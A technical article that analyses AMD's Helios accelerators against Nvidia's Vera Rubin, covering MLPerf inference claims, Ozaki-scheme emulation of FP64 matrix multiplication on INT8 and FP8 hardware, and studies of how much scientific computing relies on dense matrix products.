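A rack of 72 MI450X accelerators has room for about 39 trillion weights, so fitting a model's weights is no longer the problem, but the cache can still run out of space. Each MI450X has room for about 40 conversations of 100,000 tokens at a time, and each MI455X for about 60. An operator who runs agents with long histories could reach these limits often, while one who serves short questions may never reach them.

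### AMD's case for the smaller chip

According to ServerNews, AMD argues that the MI450X can reach the required throughput and response times at a lower operating cost when the model and its cache fit in memory. For larger models, longer contexts or more simultaneous requests, AMD recommends the MI455X. Peddie says the MI450X should also cost less to buy, though AMD has not disclosed a price.

The argument is sound for work that fits in the MI450X's memory, because the buyer gains nothing from memory that sits unused. For work limited by memory, a buyer needs three MI450X accelerators to match the capacity of two MI455X. The MI450X would be the cheaper source of memory only if it cost less than two thirds as much, including its share of the rack and the electricity. The buyer would also get 50% more compute, but might have no use for it.

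AMD may also be considering the supply of memory. A Helios rack takes 864 stacks of HBM4 with the MI455X and 576 with the MI450X, so the same number of stacks would equip 50% more racks with the MI450X. This motive is an inference from the stack counts, as neither Peddie nor ServerNews cites a price for HBM4 or evidence of a shortage. If the MI450X needs faster stacks, they may also cost more and be harder to get.

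### AMD's test of the MI455X

AMD's performance lab measured the 21,333 tokens per second per GPU in October 2026. It used a method from MLPerf Inference, a set of standard tests that the consortium MLCommons runs. The DeepSeek-R1 test has 4,388 questions. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists five collections as their source, including AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). AMD chose the Offline scenario, in which the system has all the questions from the start and can answer them in any order. The score is the total number of tokens per second.

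In July, AMD based its claims about Helios's inference speed on modelling. It also claimed up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, using its own projections of hourly prices. The 30% in the November announcement is a different claim, about throughput alone, and AMD's side of that comparison was measured.

AMD compared its result with entry 6.1-0106 in MLPerf Inference v6.1, which MLCommons published in September. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the Vera Rubin result as 1,183,327 tokens per second on 72 GPUs, or 16,435 per GPU. AMD's figure is 1.298 times as high, so AMD's arithmetic is right.

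| | AMD's test | Nvidia's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | MI455X, 432 GB | Rubin, 288 GB |
| Number of accelerators | not given | 72 |
| Offline result, tokens per second per GPU | 21,333 | 16,435 |
| Time | October 2026 | September 2026 round |
| Status | AMD's own measurement | MLPerf preview submission |
| Accuracy | not given | at least 99% of the 16-bit reference |
| Number format | not given | not given |

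"Not given" in AMD's column means neither Peddie nor ServerNews reports the figure. The accuracy row matters because a system can run faster by rounding more coarsely, but it then gets more answers wrong. The 16-bit reference version of DeepSeek-R1 gets 81.9% of the questions right, so a valid MLPerf entry must get at least about 81.1%. AMD presumably applied the same rule if it followed the method throughout. But it did not submit the result to MLPerf, where other companies could have examined the code and logs and raised objections. AMD did take part in the September round, with a cluster of 512 older MI355X accelerators that led the DeepSeek-R1 test in total throughput, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

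AMD also had at least a month longer to tune its software, which can change these scores by more than 30%. StorageReview reports that Nvidia's previous-generation GB300 NVL72 went from 5,842 to 9,821 tokens per second per GPU on this test between two MLPerf rounds, a 68% gain on the same hardware. But gains vary a lot, and Nvidia's larger 288-GPU version of that system improved by only 8% between v6.0 and v6.1. Vera Rubin first appeared in MLPerf in September, so Nvidia probably has room to improve its score, and AMD may too.

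The hardware does not fully account for the gap either. On paper, the MI455X has 15% more FP4 throughput and 6% more memory bandwidth than Rubin. In November, AMD attributed its lead partly to having up to 20% more memory bandwidth, although in July it had put the difference at 6%. If the 20% figure is correct for the system Nvidia entered, that system's memory ran at about 19.4 TB/s instead of the specified 22 TB/s. That would be plausible for a preview submission, MLPerf's category for systems that are not yet generally available. Vera Rubin systems with full-speed memory would then come closer to AMD's result.

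The Offline scenario also ignores response time, which matters to anyone waiting for an answer. MLPerf has two other scenarios for this. In Server, the first token has to arrive within 2 seconds and each later one within 80 milliseconds. In Interactive, the limits are 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds. Nvidia's results show how differently two systems can cope with these limits:

| Tokens per second per GPU | Offline | Server | Interactive |
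|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16,435 | 16,332 | 9,066 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 9,393 | 7,042 | 3,612 |

Vera Rubin loses less than 1% of its throughput in Server, while the GB300 loses 25%. Under the Interactive limits, Vera Rubin loses 45% and the GB300 62%. AMD's lead could therefore grow, shrink or vanish in a chat service or a coding tool, and the Offline result doesn't show which.

Four days after AMD's announcement, Nvidia published more results for Vera Rubin. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Nvidia led every test in the MLPerf Training v6.1 round and achieved more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agent work. Training and agent tests measure different things from the Offline scenario, so these results don't directly test AMD's 30% claim.

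AMD's result also doesn't necessarily apply to the MI450X. Each MI455X would produce the 21,333 tokens per second if it worked on about 1,700 answers at once and added a token to each every 80 milliseconds. If the conversations averaged 3,000 tokens, their cache would take 360 GB per GPU in a 16-bit format, which fits in an MI455X but not in an MI450X. In an 8-bit format, it would take 180 GB and fit in both. The MI450X could then match the MI455X's score if it really has the same bandwidth.

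## How low-precision hardware emulates FP64 matrix multiplication

The emulated DGEMM that Nvidia advertises for Rubin runs on circuits built for 8-bit numbers. Such emulation uses one of two Ozaki schemes, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. Both replace one FP64 matrix multiplication with several low-precision ones that introduce no rounding error, and combine the results. Scheme I, first published in 2012, splits the numbers into slices, while Scheme II, from 2025, works with remainders and needs fewer multiplications.

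### How an 8-bit multiplication can be exact

A matrix unit takes in short numbers but adds up their products in a longer format. INT8 units add in 32-bit integers, and FP8 units add in FP32, which has 24 significant bits. The product of two b-bit numbers fits in 2b bits, and adding up k such products takes at most log₂ k more. The whole sum is therefore exact as long as

2b + log₂ k ≤ w,

where w is the number of bits in the longer format.

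An INT8 number has 7 bits plus a sign, and w is 31, so the condition holds for sums of up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 products. Software can break up longer sums. FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format, has 11 significant bits, but its units add in FP32, so each input can use only 6 bits at k = 4,096. Early versions of scheme I for AI hardware used FP16. *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota, 2023) moved it to INT8, which holds more usable bits in less memory and ran two to four times as fast on the hardware of the time.

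### Ozaki scheme I: slices

Scheme I resembles long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to compute 1,234 × 5,678. It can cut the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and multiply each piece of one by each piece of the other:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts 10,000 times
- 12 × 78 = 936 and 34 × 56 = 1,904, which count 100 times
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts once

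The total is 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, the exact answer. Leaving out the last product would change the result by 0.04%, so a machine can skip it when three correct digits are enough.

For matrices A and B, the scheme has four steps:

1. Scale. The software finds the largest entry in each row of A and writes every entry of that row as a multiple of the same power of two. It does the same for each column of B. Every entry of the result combines one row with one column, so the scale factors are easy to undo at the end.
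2. Slice. The first slice of A is a matrix that holds the top 7 bits of every entry, the second slice holds the next 7 bits, and so on. B gets the same treatment.
3. Multiply. The INT8 units multiply slices of A by slices of B, exactly.
4. Rescale and add. The software shifts each product to its proper place and adds them all up in FP64.

Errors come only from the bits that the slices leave out and from rounding in the fourth step. Native DGEMM can round at each of the k additions that produce an entry, whereas scheme I rounds once for each slice product it adds, perhaps 36 times. The emulated result can therefore be more accurate than the native one, as Ootomo and colleagues point out.

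Covering FP64's 53 significant bits takes eight 7-bit slices, which hold 56 bits, because seven hold only 49. Seven slices are enough if only the first stores a sign and the other six use all 8 bits, which gives 7 + 6 × 8 = 55 bits. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, uses an encoding of this type. *Performance Enhancement of the Ozaki Scheme on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2024) also puts the minimum at 7 or 8 slices, even for matrices that are easy to multiply accurately.

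With S slices per matrix, there are S² pairs to multiply. The software can skip the pairs that affect only digits beyond the precision of the result, like 34 × 78 above. It multiplies slices i and j only if i + j ≤ S + 1, which leaves S(S + 1)/2 products, or 28 for seven slices and 36 for eight. The number still grows roughly with the square of S, and going from eight slices to nine adds nine multiplications.

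The shared scale in step 1 also causes trouble when the entries of a row differ greatly in size. If the largest entry is 1 and another is about 2⁻²⁰, the smaller one starts 20 bits further down, and its first two slices are empty. Keeping all 53 of its bits takes 73 bits in total, or 11 slices and 66 products. Native FP64 doesn't have this problem because every number has its own exponent.

### Ozaki scheme II: remainders

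Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, replaced the slices with remainders. Take the row (12, 7) and the column (9, 5). Their product is 12 × 9 + 7 × 5 = 143. The same answer can be found without multiplying any number larger than 8. First choose three moduli, 5, 7 and 9, no two of which share a factor (mathematicians call such numbers coprime). Then replace every input by its remainder after division by each modulus, and multiply the remainders:

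| Modulus | (12, 7) becomes | (9, 5) becomes | Sum of products | Its remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | (5, 0) | (2, 5) | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | (3, 7) | (0, 5) | 35 | 8 |

The answer must leave remainders 3, 3 and 8 when divided by 5, 7 and 9. These moduli are coprime, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the same combination of remainders recurs only every 5 × 7 × 9 = 315 numbers. The only number from 0 to 314 that fits is 143.

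Nobody has to search for that number. For each modulus there is a weight that leaves remainder 1 for that modulus and 0 for the other two. The weights here are 126, 225 and 280, and

3 × 126 + 3 × 225 + 8 × 280 = 3,293.

Dividing 3,293 by 315 leaves 143. The weights depend only on the moduli, so software can compute them once and keep them in a table.

The full scheme does this for whole matrices. It scales the rows of A and the columns of B by powers of two and drops the fractional parts, leaving only integers. For each modulus, it forms one matrix of remainders from A and one from B, and the INT8 units multiply the two. The software then reduces each product to its remainders, uses the weights to rebuild every entry from them, and undoes the scaling. The weights are too long for a single FP64 number, so Ozaki and colleagues used pairs of FP64 numbers in the rebuilding step. Some native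 FP64 is therefore still useful for emulation.

Real matrices contain negative numbers, so the remainders for a modulus m run from about −m/2 to m/2. This lets the remainders for moduli of up to 256 fit into INT8. The results run from −M/2 to M/2, where M is the product of all the moduli.

A result outside the range wraps around, and the remainders don't reveal the error. In the toy case, (12, 7)·(19, 13) is 319, but the three remainders correspond to 4. The software has to choose a scaling that prevents this before it knows the results. In its fast mode, it bounds each entry of the product by the length of the row times the length of the column (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). In its accurate mode, it first multiplies coarse versions of the two matrices, with every entry made positive and rounded up. This takes one extra low-precision multiplication but gives a tighter bound, so the software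 can keep more bits of each input.

### Why 15 or 16 moduli

Scheme II multiplies each remainder matrix of A only by the matching one of B, so it needs one product per modulus. It needs more moduli when the results can get larger.

Keeping 53 bits of each input gives products of up to 106 bits. With n = 4,096, adding up the products can take another 12 bits, and the sign takes one more. M therefore needs about 53 + 53 + 12 + 1 = 119 bits. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) puts the contribution of one modulus at about 7.9 bits, slightly less than 8 because only one modulus can be 256 and the others have to be smaller. The usual list begins 256, 255, 253, 251, 247, 241, and its first entries add up as follows:

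| Moduli | Bits in M | Bits left for each input at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 110.2 | 48 |
| 15 | 117.8 | 52 |
| 16 | 125.4 | 56 |

The worst case requires 16 moduli, because 15 provide one bit too few. It occurs only when every product in a sum has the largest possible size and the same sign, which rarely happens, so 15 are often enough. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) gives 14 as the minimum in principle, but that count covers only the 106 bits of the products and leaves almost no bits for the growth of the sum.

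Scheme II needs 16 products, compared with 28 to 36 for scheme I, and the difference grows with precision. Keeping 106 bits of each input instead of 53 would take 16 slices and 136 products in scheme I, and about 30 moduli and 30 products in scheme II.

### The speed ceiling

If an emulated multiplication consists of 16 low-precision multiplications of the same size, it can't run faster than a sixteenth of the low-precision rate:

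ceiling = low-precision peak / number of products.

AMD's MI355X has an INT8 peak of about 5,000 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by 16 gives 312 TFLOPS of emulated FP64, or 3.98 times the chip's native 78.6 TFLOPS. Scheme I with eight slices would reach at most 139 TFLOPS, or 1.8 times the native rate.

The gain from emulation depends as much on how slow a chip's native FP64 is as on how fast its INT8 is. Nvidia's B200 has 10% less INT8 throughput than the MI355X, but its ceiling for emulated FP64 is 7 times its native rate because that native rate is only 40 TFLOPS.

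Emulation may not speed up FP64 matrix multiplication on the MI430X. AMD's product page gives no INT8 rate, but if the chip runs INT8 at half its FP4 rate of 9.2 PFLOPS, the same ratio as on the MI355X, emulation could reach at most 4,600 / 16 = 288 TFLOPS, which equals the native vector rate. Real programs would fall short of that limit, so native arithmetic would be faster at every matrix size.

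### FP8 needs three products per modulus

Nvidia's newer chips are much slower at INT8 arithmetic than the B200. Uchino and colleagues list 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second for the B200, 150 trillion for the B300 and 250 trillion for Rubin. INT8 emulation on Rubin can therefore reach at most about 16 TFLOPS of FP64, half the chip's native FP64 rate. Rubin is 70 times as fast at FP8 as at INT8, so emulation on it has to use FP8.

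FP8 suits the Ozaki schemes less well. The variant they use, E4M3, has only 4 significant bits and uses another 4 for an exponent, which doesn't help store a remainder. It can represent every integer from −16 to 16, but not 17, so remainders fit into it directly only for moduli up to 32. That range contains few coprime moduli, and even with all of them, Uchino and colleagues could reach only about 48 bits, far short of 119.

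*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed that Scheme I works on FP8 without any change in principle. But on FP8 it needs at least 11 slices, which means 121 products, or 66 if the software skips the least significant ones.

For scheme II, Uchino and colleagues write each remainder as two digits, for instance in base 16. Multiplying two-digit numbers normally takes four products, and a method known as Karatsuba's reduces this to three. To multiply 35 = 2 × 16 + 3 by 52 = 3 × 16 + 4, it computes

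- the product of the first digits, 2 × 3 = 6
- the product of the second digits, 3 × 4 = 12
- the product of the digit sums, (2 + 3) × (3 + 4) = 35

The middle term is then 35 − 6 − 12 = 17, and the answer is 6 × 256 + 17 × 16 + 12 = 1,820. In the actual scheme, each of these small multiplications is a whole FP8 matrix multiplication.

This works for moduli up to 513. A square modulus allows a second way to avoid computing a product. With modulus 1,089 = 33² and digits in base 33, the product of the first digits is multiplied by 1,089, so its remainder is zero and the hardware can skip that product. The hardware still computes the other three products, but the digits no longer have to leave room for their sums, so these moduli can be larger. Uchino and colleagues reached 111.8 bits with 12 moduli, six of them squares.

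Matsuoka counts 3r + 1 matrix products for FP8 emulation with r moduli, or 37 with 12 moduli. The extra product is the coarse multiplication that sets the scaling. INT8 emulation needs r + 1 products, or 16 with 15 moduli. FP8 emulation therefore needs about 2.3 times as many, so INT8 is better on any chip where it runs at least half as fast as FP8.

| Chip | Format | Low-precision peak, trillion operations per second | Products | Ceiling, TFLOPS | Native FP64, TFLOPS | Ratio |
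|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | INT8 | 1,979 | 16 | 124 | 67 | 1.8 |
| MI355X | INT8 | 5,000 | 16 | 312 | 78.6 | 4.0 |
| B200 | INT8 | 4,500 | 16 | 281 | 40 | 7.0 |
| B300 | FP8 | 5,000 | 37 | 135 | 1.3 | 104 |
| Rubin | FP8 | 17,500 | 37 | 473 | 33 (vector) | 14 |

Twelve moduli are a slightly optimistic choice, because 111.8 bits leave only 49 for each input at n = 4,096 by the worst-case count used above for INT8. A thirteenth modulus would raise the total to 120.7 bits but would require 40 products instead of 37, lowering the ceilings to 125 TFLOPS on the B300 and 438 on Rubin.

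Świrydowicz and colleagues give much higher FP8 ceilings, 9.38 times the native rate on the B200 and 641 times on the B300. Both figures are too high because they count only 12 products, one per modulus. The B300 figure also uses a peak of 10 PFLOPS, which applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. With 37 products and the rate for dense matrices, the ratios are about 3 and 104. These errors make emulation look faster than it is, so they don't favor AMD's argument.

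FP4 is faster still, but its range is too small to hold the digit sums exactly. Uchino and colleagues estimate that replacing each FP8 product would take three FP4 products. FP4 would therefore have to be more than three times as fast as FP8 to be worth using, and on Rubin it is only twice as fast.

### Why the matrices have to be large

The ceiling counts only the multiplications. Emulation also has to scale the inputs, compute the remainders, and rebuild the results, and the remainder matrices take up memory. For n×n matrices, this extra work grows with n², because it handles each input and output a fixed number of times, while the multiplications grow with n³. The extra work can therefore take most of the time in a small multiplication but adds little time in a large enough one.

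Uchino and colleagues give a formula for the running time that makes it possible to estimate where the balance lies. With 16 INT8 moduli in fast mode, the multiplications take 32n³ operations, and the rest costs about as much time as moving 236n² bytes to and from memory. Inserting the MI355X's peak rates, 5,000 trillion operations and 8 TB per second, gives these speeds:

| n | Share of time spent multiplying | Emulated speed, TFLOPS | Compared with native peak |
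|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18% | 57 | 0.7 times |
| 4,096 | 47% | 147 | 1.9 times |
| 16,384 | 78% | 244 | 3.1 times |

These are optimistic, since the calculation uses peak rates throughout and leaves out the time it takes to start each step on the GPU.

To gain much from emulation, a program also needs matrix products that are large in every dimension. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector uses each entry of the matrix once, so the software would have to compute 16 remainders for an entry to do one multiplication and one addition with it. Long, thin matrices have a milder form of the same problem.

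Faster matrix units raise the required matrix size. The GPU's ordinary integer circuits compute the remainders. According to Matsuoka, Nvidia's current software uses 16 instructions per modulus for each input number, or 192 for 12 moduli. He estimates that conversion takes longer than multiplication below n ≈ 350 on the GB300, which pairs B300 GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, and below n ≈ 1,200 on Rubin, whose FP8 units are 3.5 times as fast.

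Conversion again slows Matsuoka's design somewhat when the matrices are very large. The design computes the remainders on the chip whenever a block of the result needs them, which avoids writing them to memory but means converting the same inputs several times. He estimates that this limits Rubin to 235 TFLOPS, about half its ceiling, or to 148 TFLOPS with a lower estimate of the chip's integer speed. Nvidia's published 200 TFLOPS, 42% of the ceiling, lies between the two, so conversion could well be what limits it. Matsuoka proposes checking this by measuring the speed at a range of matrix sizes.

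### Error bounds

The multiplications in scheme II are exact, so its errors come from two places. Truncation to integers cuts off the end of each input, and the rebuilding step rounds the result. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme*, proved a limit on the total. It applies to the INT8 version in accurate mode, for sums of up to 2¹⁷ products. For the entry in row i and column j of the result, it has the form

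|error| ≤ δ_j × Σ_h |a_ih| + ε_i × Σ_h |b_hj| + k × ε_i × δ_j + rounding.

Here ε_i is the most that truncation can cut from any entry in row i of A, and δ_j is the same limit for column j of B. The first sum runs over row i of A and the second over column j of B. The rounding term covers error from the rebuilding step and is normally about as large as a few FP64 roundings of the result.

The theorem also gives the size of the cut:

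ε_i ≤ p_i × √(c_i / (32(M − 1))),

where p_i is the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the largest entry in the row, and c_i is the largest value in row i of the coarse product. For k = 4,096, c_i is at most 2²⁴. With 16 moduli, the cut is then at most about 2⁻⁵³ of the row's largest entry, which is FP64 precision for that entry. With 15 moduli it is about 2⁻⁴⁹, and with 14 about 2⁻⁴⁶. Each additional modulus makes the cut 14 to 16 times smaller, a gain of almost four bits.

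But ε_i depends on the largest entry of the row, and smaller entries lose just as much in absolute terms. An entry of 10⁻¹² in a row whose largest entry is 1 keeps only about 13 of its 53 bits, or four decimal digits. This is harmless if the entry contributes little to the result. But if it is multiplied by an entry of 10¹² in the column of B, and the 1 is multiplied by another 1, both products are 1 and the sum is 2. If both matrices are cut at 2⁻⁵³ of their largest entries, the bound allows an error of about 0.0002 in that sum, whereas native FP64 would get about 15 digits right.

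This kind of error depends on how the sizes of the entries vary within rows and columns, and the condition number of a matrix doesn't predict it. Adding moduli reduces the error, but each one requires another matrix product. Rescaling the matrices beforehand can also help if the program's structure allows it.

Uchino and colleagues also derived a looser bound that software can evaluate with a few matrix-vector products, which take little computation compared with the multiplication itself. A library could use this bound to choose the number of moduli for each pair of matrices. In their own check, with sums of 8,192 products on an Nvidia RTX 4090, the actual errors stayed below both bounds. The theorem assumes moduli of at most 256, so it doesn't directly cover the FP8 version of the method, whose moduli go up to 1,089.

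Remainders can't represent the special values in the FP64 standard, such as infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations like 0/0), so Ozaki and colleagues suggest that software check for them and use native FP64 in those cases.

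## What AMD found by profiling eleven applications and benchmarks

The value of emulation depends on how much of scientific computing consists of large matrix multiplications. To investigate this, Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled eleven programs on AMD's MI350X and MI355X, two versions of the same chip that differ mainly in power and clock speed.

### The eleven programs

Most of the eleven are proxy applications, short programs that imitate the main calculation of a much larger simulation code so that engineers can try out new hardware without moving the whole code to it.

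| Program | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| XSBench | Neutrons in a reactor, followed by random sampling |
| Kripke | Particle transport, solved for fixed directions of travel |
| CloverLeaf | Compressible fluids flowing through a fixed grid |
| Laghos | Compressible fluids on a high-order mesh that moves with the material |
| PENNANT | The same kind of flow on irregular meshes |
| TeaLeaf | Heat conduction |
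| CEED Bake-Off | High-order finite-element methods for differential equations |
| LAMMPS | Molecular dynamics, the motion of atoms under classical forces |
| rocHPL | AMD's version of HPL: dense linear equations |
| rocHPCG | Sparse linear equations, solved by repeated approximation |
| BabelStream | Memory bandwidth |

LAMMPS is the only full production code in the table. The last three programs are pure benchmarks.

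The researchers ran the programs in 47 configurations and plotted 131 kernels. A kernel is a single routine that runs on the GPU, and one program can have many. Placing a kernel on a roofline plot requires measuring the FP64 operations it performs, the bytes it moves and the time it takes.

Most of the workloads fell below the MI355X's ridge point of 9.8 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limited them. A smaller group came close to the chip's arithmetic limit. Only one of the eleven programs had a dominant DGEMM kernel, and it must be rocHPL.

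Researchers have known for years that bandwidth limits most simulation codes. *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (2018) reported that only six of 20 proxy applications appeared to be compute-bound, and that a weather proxy reached about 6% of the processor's peak. It recommended that the field pay less attention to FLOPS. A chip designer could go further and conclude that FP64 units waste space on the chip.

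### Less FP64 moves the ridge point

Świrydowicz and colleagues object that many kernels that are bandwidth-bound on the MI355X would become compute-bound on chips with less native FP64. By their count, about 50 of the 131 kernels would be compute-bound on Rubin, whose ridge point is 1.5 operations per byte, and roughly 100 on the MI455X, whose ridge point is 0.21. The MI430X has a ridge point of 12.4, higher than the MI355X's.

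The seven-point stencil shows what this does to running times. One pass over a billion points takes 8 billion operations and moves 16 GB. If the chip can overlap the two perfectly, the slower one sets the running time:

| Chip | Moving the data, ms | Arithmetic, ms | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 2.0 | 0.10 | bandwidth |
| Rubin | 0.73 | 0.24 | bandwidth |
| MI455X | 0.69 | 1.6 | arithmetic |
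| MI430X | 0.69 | 0.03 | bandwidth |

On the MI455X the stencil has crossed the ridge, which means it no longer benefits from all of the chip's bandwidth. A kernel that crosses the ridge doesn't necessarily run slower than it did on the older MI355X. The stencil's pass takes 1.6 milliseconds on the MI455X, with the memory idle for more than half of that time, compared with 2 milliseconds on the MI355X.

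The next table gives the highest speed, in TFLOPS, that the roofline allows at several intensities. An asterisk marks the cases limited by arithmetic.

| Operations per byte | MI355X | Rubin | MI455X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 11 | 5* | 11.7 |
| 3 | 24 | 33* | 5* | 70 |
| 8 | 64 | 33* | 5* | 186 |
| 20 | 78.6* | 33* | 5* | 288* |

A kernel at 3 operations per byte is compute-bound on Rubin, but its performance ceiling is still 38% higher there than on the MI355X. Rubin falls behind only above 33 / 8 = 4.1 operations per byte. The study does not report how many kernels are above that level, so it is unclear how many of the 50 would slow down. The MI455X falls behind much earlier, at 0.63, and at 3 operations per byte it reaches about a fifth of the MI355X's speed. This is expected because AMD sells the MI455X for AI, but it makes the chip a poor choice for a laboratory that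 runs simulations.

In the same data, as many as 80 of the 131 kernels would stay bandwidth-bound on Rubin, and the MI430X can be at most 6% faster on those. Its advantage grows with arithmetic intensity, to 2.1 times at 3 operations per byte and 5.6 times at 8. The advertised 8.7 times applies only to kernels above 12.4 operations per byte.

These rough projections assume that a kernel can reach the peak arithmetic rate, which a kernel that mostly adds cannot. They also apply intensities measured on one chip to chips with different caches, although a larger cache can reduce memory traffic and so raise the intensity. Both effects would push more kernels across the ridge, so the counts of 50 and 100 may be too low. Świrydowicz and colleagues plan to check their projections when the MI430X becomes available in 2027.

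Even Matsuoka, who argues for emulation, writes that Nvidia's B300 imposes a regression on every scientific code that doesn't use it. He and AMD's researchers disagree about how many codes can't use emulation.

### Where "less than 10%" comes from

Kampman (2026), in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*, reported from SC26 that, according to AMD, the Ozaki schemes fit less than 10% of high-performance computing workloads. In AMD's profiling study, this figure is the share of "the HPC ecosystem" made up of workloads whose main computation is a sufficiently large and dense matrix multiplication.

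Świrydowicz and colleagues don't show how they arrived at this number. The only matching result in the paper is one program in eleven, or 9.1%. If that is the source, the number depends heavily on which programs were included. It would be zero without rocHPL, which is a benchmark and doesn't simulate anything, and 17% (two in twelve) with the addition of, for example, a chemistry code dominated by matrix multiplication. Even if the eleven were a random sample of all scientific programs, which they are not, one in eleven would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 0.2% to 41% (the exact 95% confidence interval).

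The ratio also gives every program the same weight, but supercomputers spend most of their time on a few. NERSC, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, found that ten codes make up half of its workload and fifty make up 84%. More than 600 others make up the rest. A type of calculation could therefore appear in few programs and still use much of a machine's time.

The word "dominant" matters as well. Suppose a program spends 40% of its time in DGEMM. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a share p of the running time by a factor s makes the whole program

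1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. With p = 0.4 and s = 4, the program runs 1.4 times as fast. Many users would be glad of that, even though DGEMM doesn't dominate their code. On the other hand, a program can spend nearly all its time on matrix products that are too small for emulation to speed up.

### The missing fields

Of the eleven programs, eight are not pure benchmarks, and five of those eight simulate fluids or particle transport. None of the eleven calculates the behavior of electrons in molecules and solids. This is a serious gap because such calculations use a lot of computer time and dense linear algebra.

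*Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the use of NERSC's machines, which serve more than 12,000 scientists. Density functional theory, the standard approximate method for calculating electronic structure, took more than 30% of the yearly cycles, and other quantum chemistry took 2.6%. Nuclear and high-energy physics took over 18%, mostly for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates the strong nuclear force on a four-dimensional grid. AMD's set covers none of these fields, so it leaves out about half of NERSC's workload.

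Not all of that work is suited to emulation. *VASP on a GPU* (2011) describes VASP, a widely used density functional theory program, as heavily dependent on both fast Fourier transforms and BLAS, the standard set of linear algebra routines that includes DGEMM. The Fourier transforms and many of the BLAS routines are not DGEMM calls. Lattice quantum chromodynamics constantly multiplies matrices, but they are 3×3, which is far too small for an Ozaki scheme.

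Still, the gap is large enough to matter for AMD's figure. If runs dominated by large matrix products made up a third of the density functional theory work at NERSC, they would use 10% of the center's cycles, not counting other fields. Świrydowicz and colleagues say they will extend the work to a broader set of production codes.

### How much time programs spend in GEMM

Years before the current dispute, a Japanese-led team measured the time spent in matrix multiplication across a much larger set of programs than AMD's. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020) examined whether scientific computing would benefit from matrix units at all. The team ran 77 benchmarks and proxy applications on a server with two Intel Xeon processors. For programs that call a mathematics library, they intercepted the calls. Many of the others use hand-written routines,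 so the team also inspected 598 places in the source code by eye.

Only ten of the 77 programs multiplied dense matrices or handed dense linear algebra to a library. These had the largest shares of running time in GEMM:

| Program | Field | Time in GEMM |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | Benchmark | 77% |
| Laghos | Fluid dynamics | 41% |
| MILC (two versions) | Lattice quantum chromodynamics | 40% and 36% |
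| NTChem | Quantum chemistry | 26% |
| botsspar | Sparse linear algebra | 19% |
| bt331 | Fluid dynamics | 14% |
| socorro | Electronic structure | 10% |

The 77 programs spent an average of 3.5% of their time in GEMM. Only HPL spent more than half its time there, so GEMM was "dominant", read strictly, in one program of the 77. This supports AMD's broader point better than AMD's own sample does, and it comes from a team that does not sell the MI430X. The team, which included Matsuoka, concluded that traditional scientific computing used GEMM too little to justify the wide adoption of matrix units. Matsuoka's present case for emulation relies on recasting other kinds of calculation as matrix products.

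AMD's set and the one studied by Domke and colleagues both include some version of HPL, HPCG, XSBench, LAMMPS and Laghos. The two studies agree on the first four. But Domke and colleagues found that Laghos spent 41% of its running time in GEMM, while AMD's researchers count it among the programs without a dominant DGEMM. Both can be right, since 41% is less than half and the studies used different hardware and probably different settings. Domke and colleagues also say Laghos was the only proxy in its group that was not highly optimized, so a better version might spend its time differently.

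Their average has the same weakness as AMD's because it counts each of the 77 programs equally, so the team also weighted the results by how supercomputers were used. Japan's K computer spent 45% of its time on materials science, 23% on chemistry and 13% on geoscience. Using one or more proxy programs to represent each field, they estimated that matrix units four times as fast as ordinary units would have saved 5.3% of the machine's time, and infinitely fast ones would have saved 7.1%. For the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, the fourfold speedup would have saved 11.5%.

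These results depend on which programs represent each field. Nearly all of the 7.1% comes from chemistry: NTChem spends about 27% of its time in GEMM and related library routines, and 27% of chemistry's 23% share is about 6%. Materials science adds nothing because the three programs chosen to represent it, which simulate fluids, molecules and the strong force, don't use GEMM. If materials science resembled socorro, the upper limit would rise from 7% to about 12%, and if it resembled NTChem, to 19%. The Argonne figure depends mostly on Laghos, which represents all of physics there.

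The K computer's records give a much higher number. In the year to March 2019, programs that probably contained a GEMM routine used 53.4% of the node hours for which the operator had data. The records don't show how long those programs spent in the routine, and some may hardly ever have called it, so 53.4% is a generous upper limit on the share of time spent in GEMM.

### Measurements on a working supercomputer

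Data from the GPUs in NERSC's Perlmutter provide a more direct check because they were collected while scientists were using the system. For *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) sampled 6,144 Nvidia A100 GPUs every second throughout July 2024, collecting about 16 billion samples. The data cover those GPUs' whole workload, so the results don't depend on a choice of representative programs. The team calls the results preliminary.

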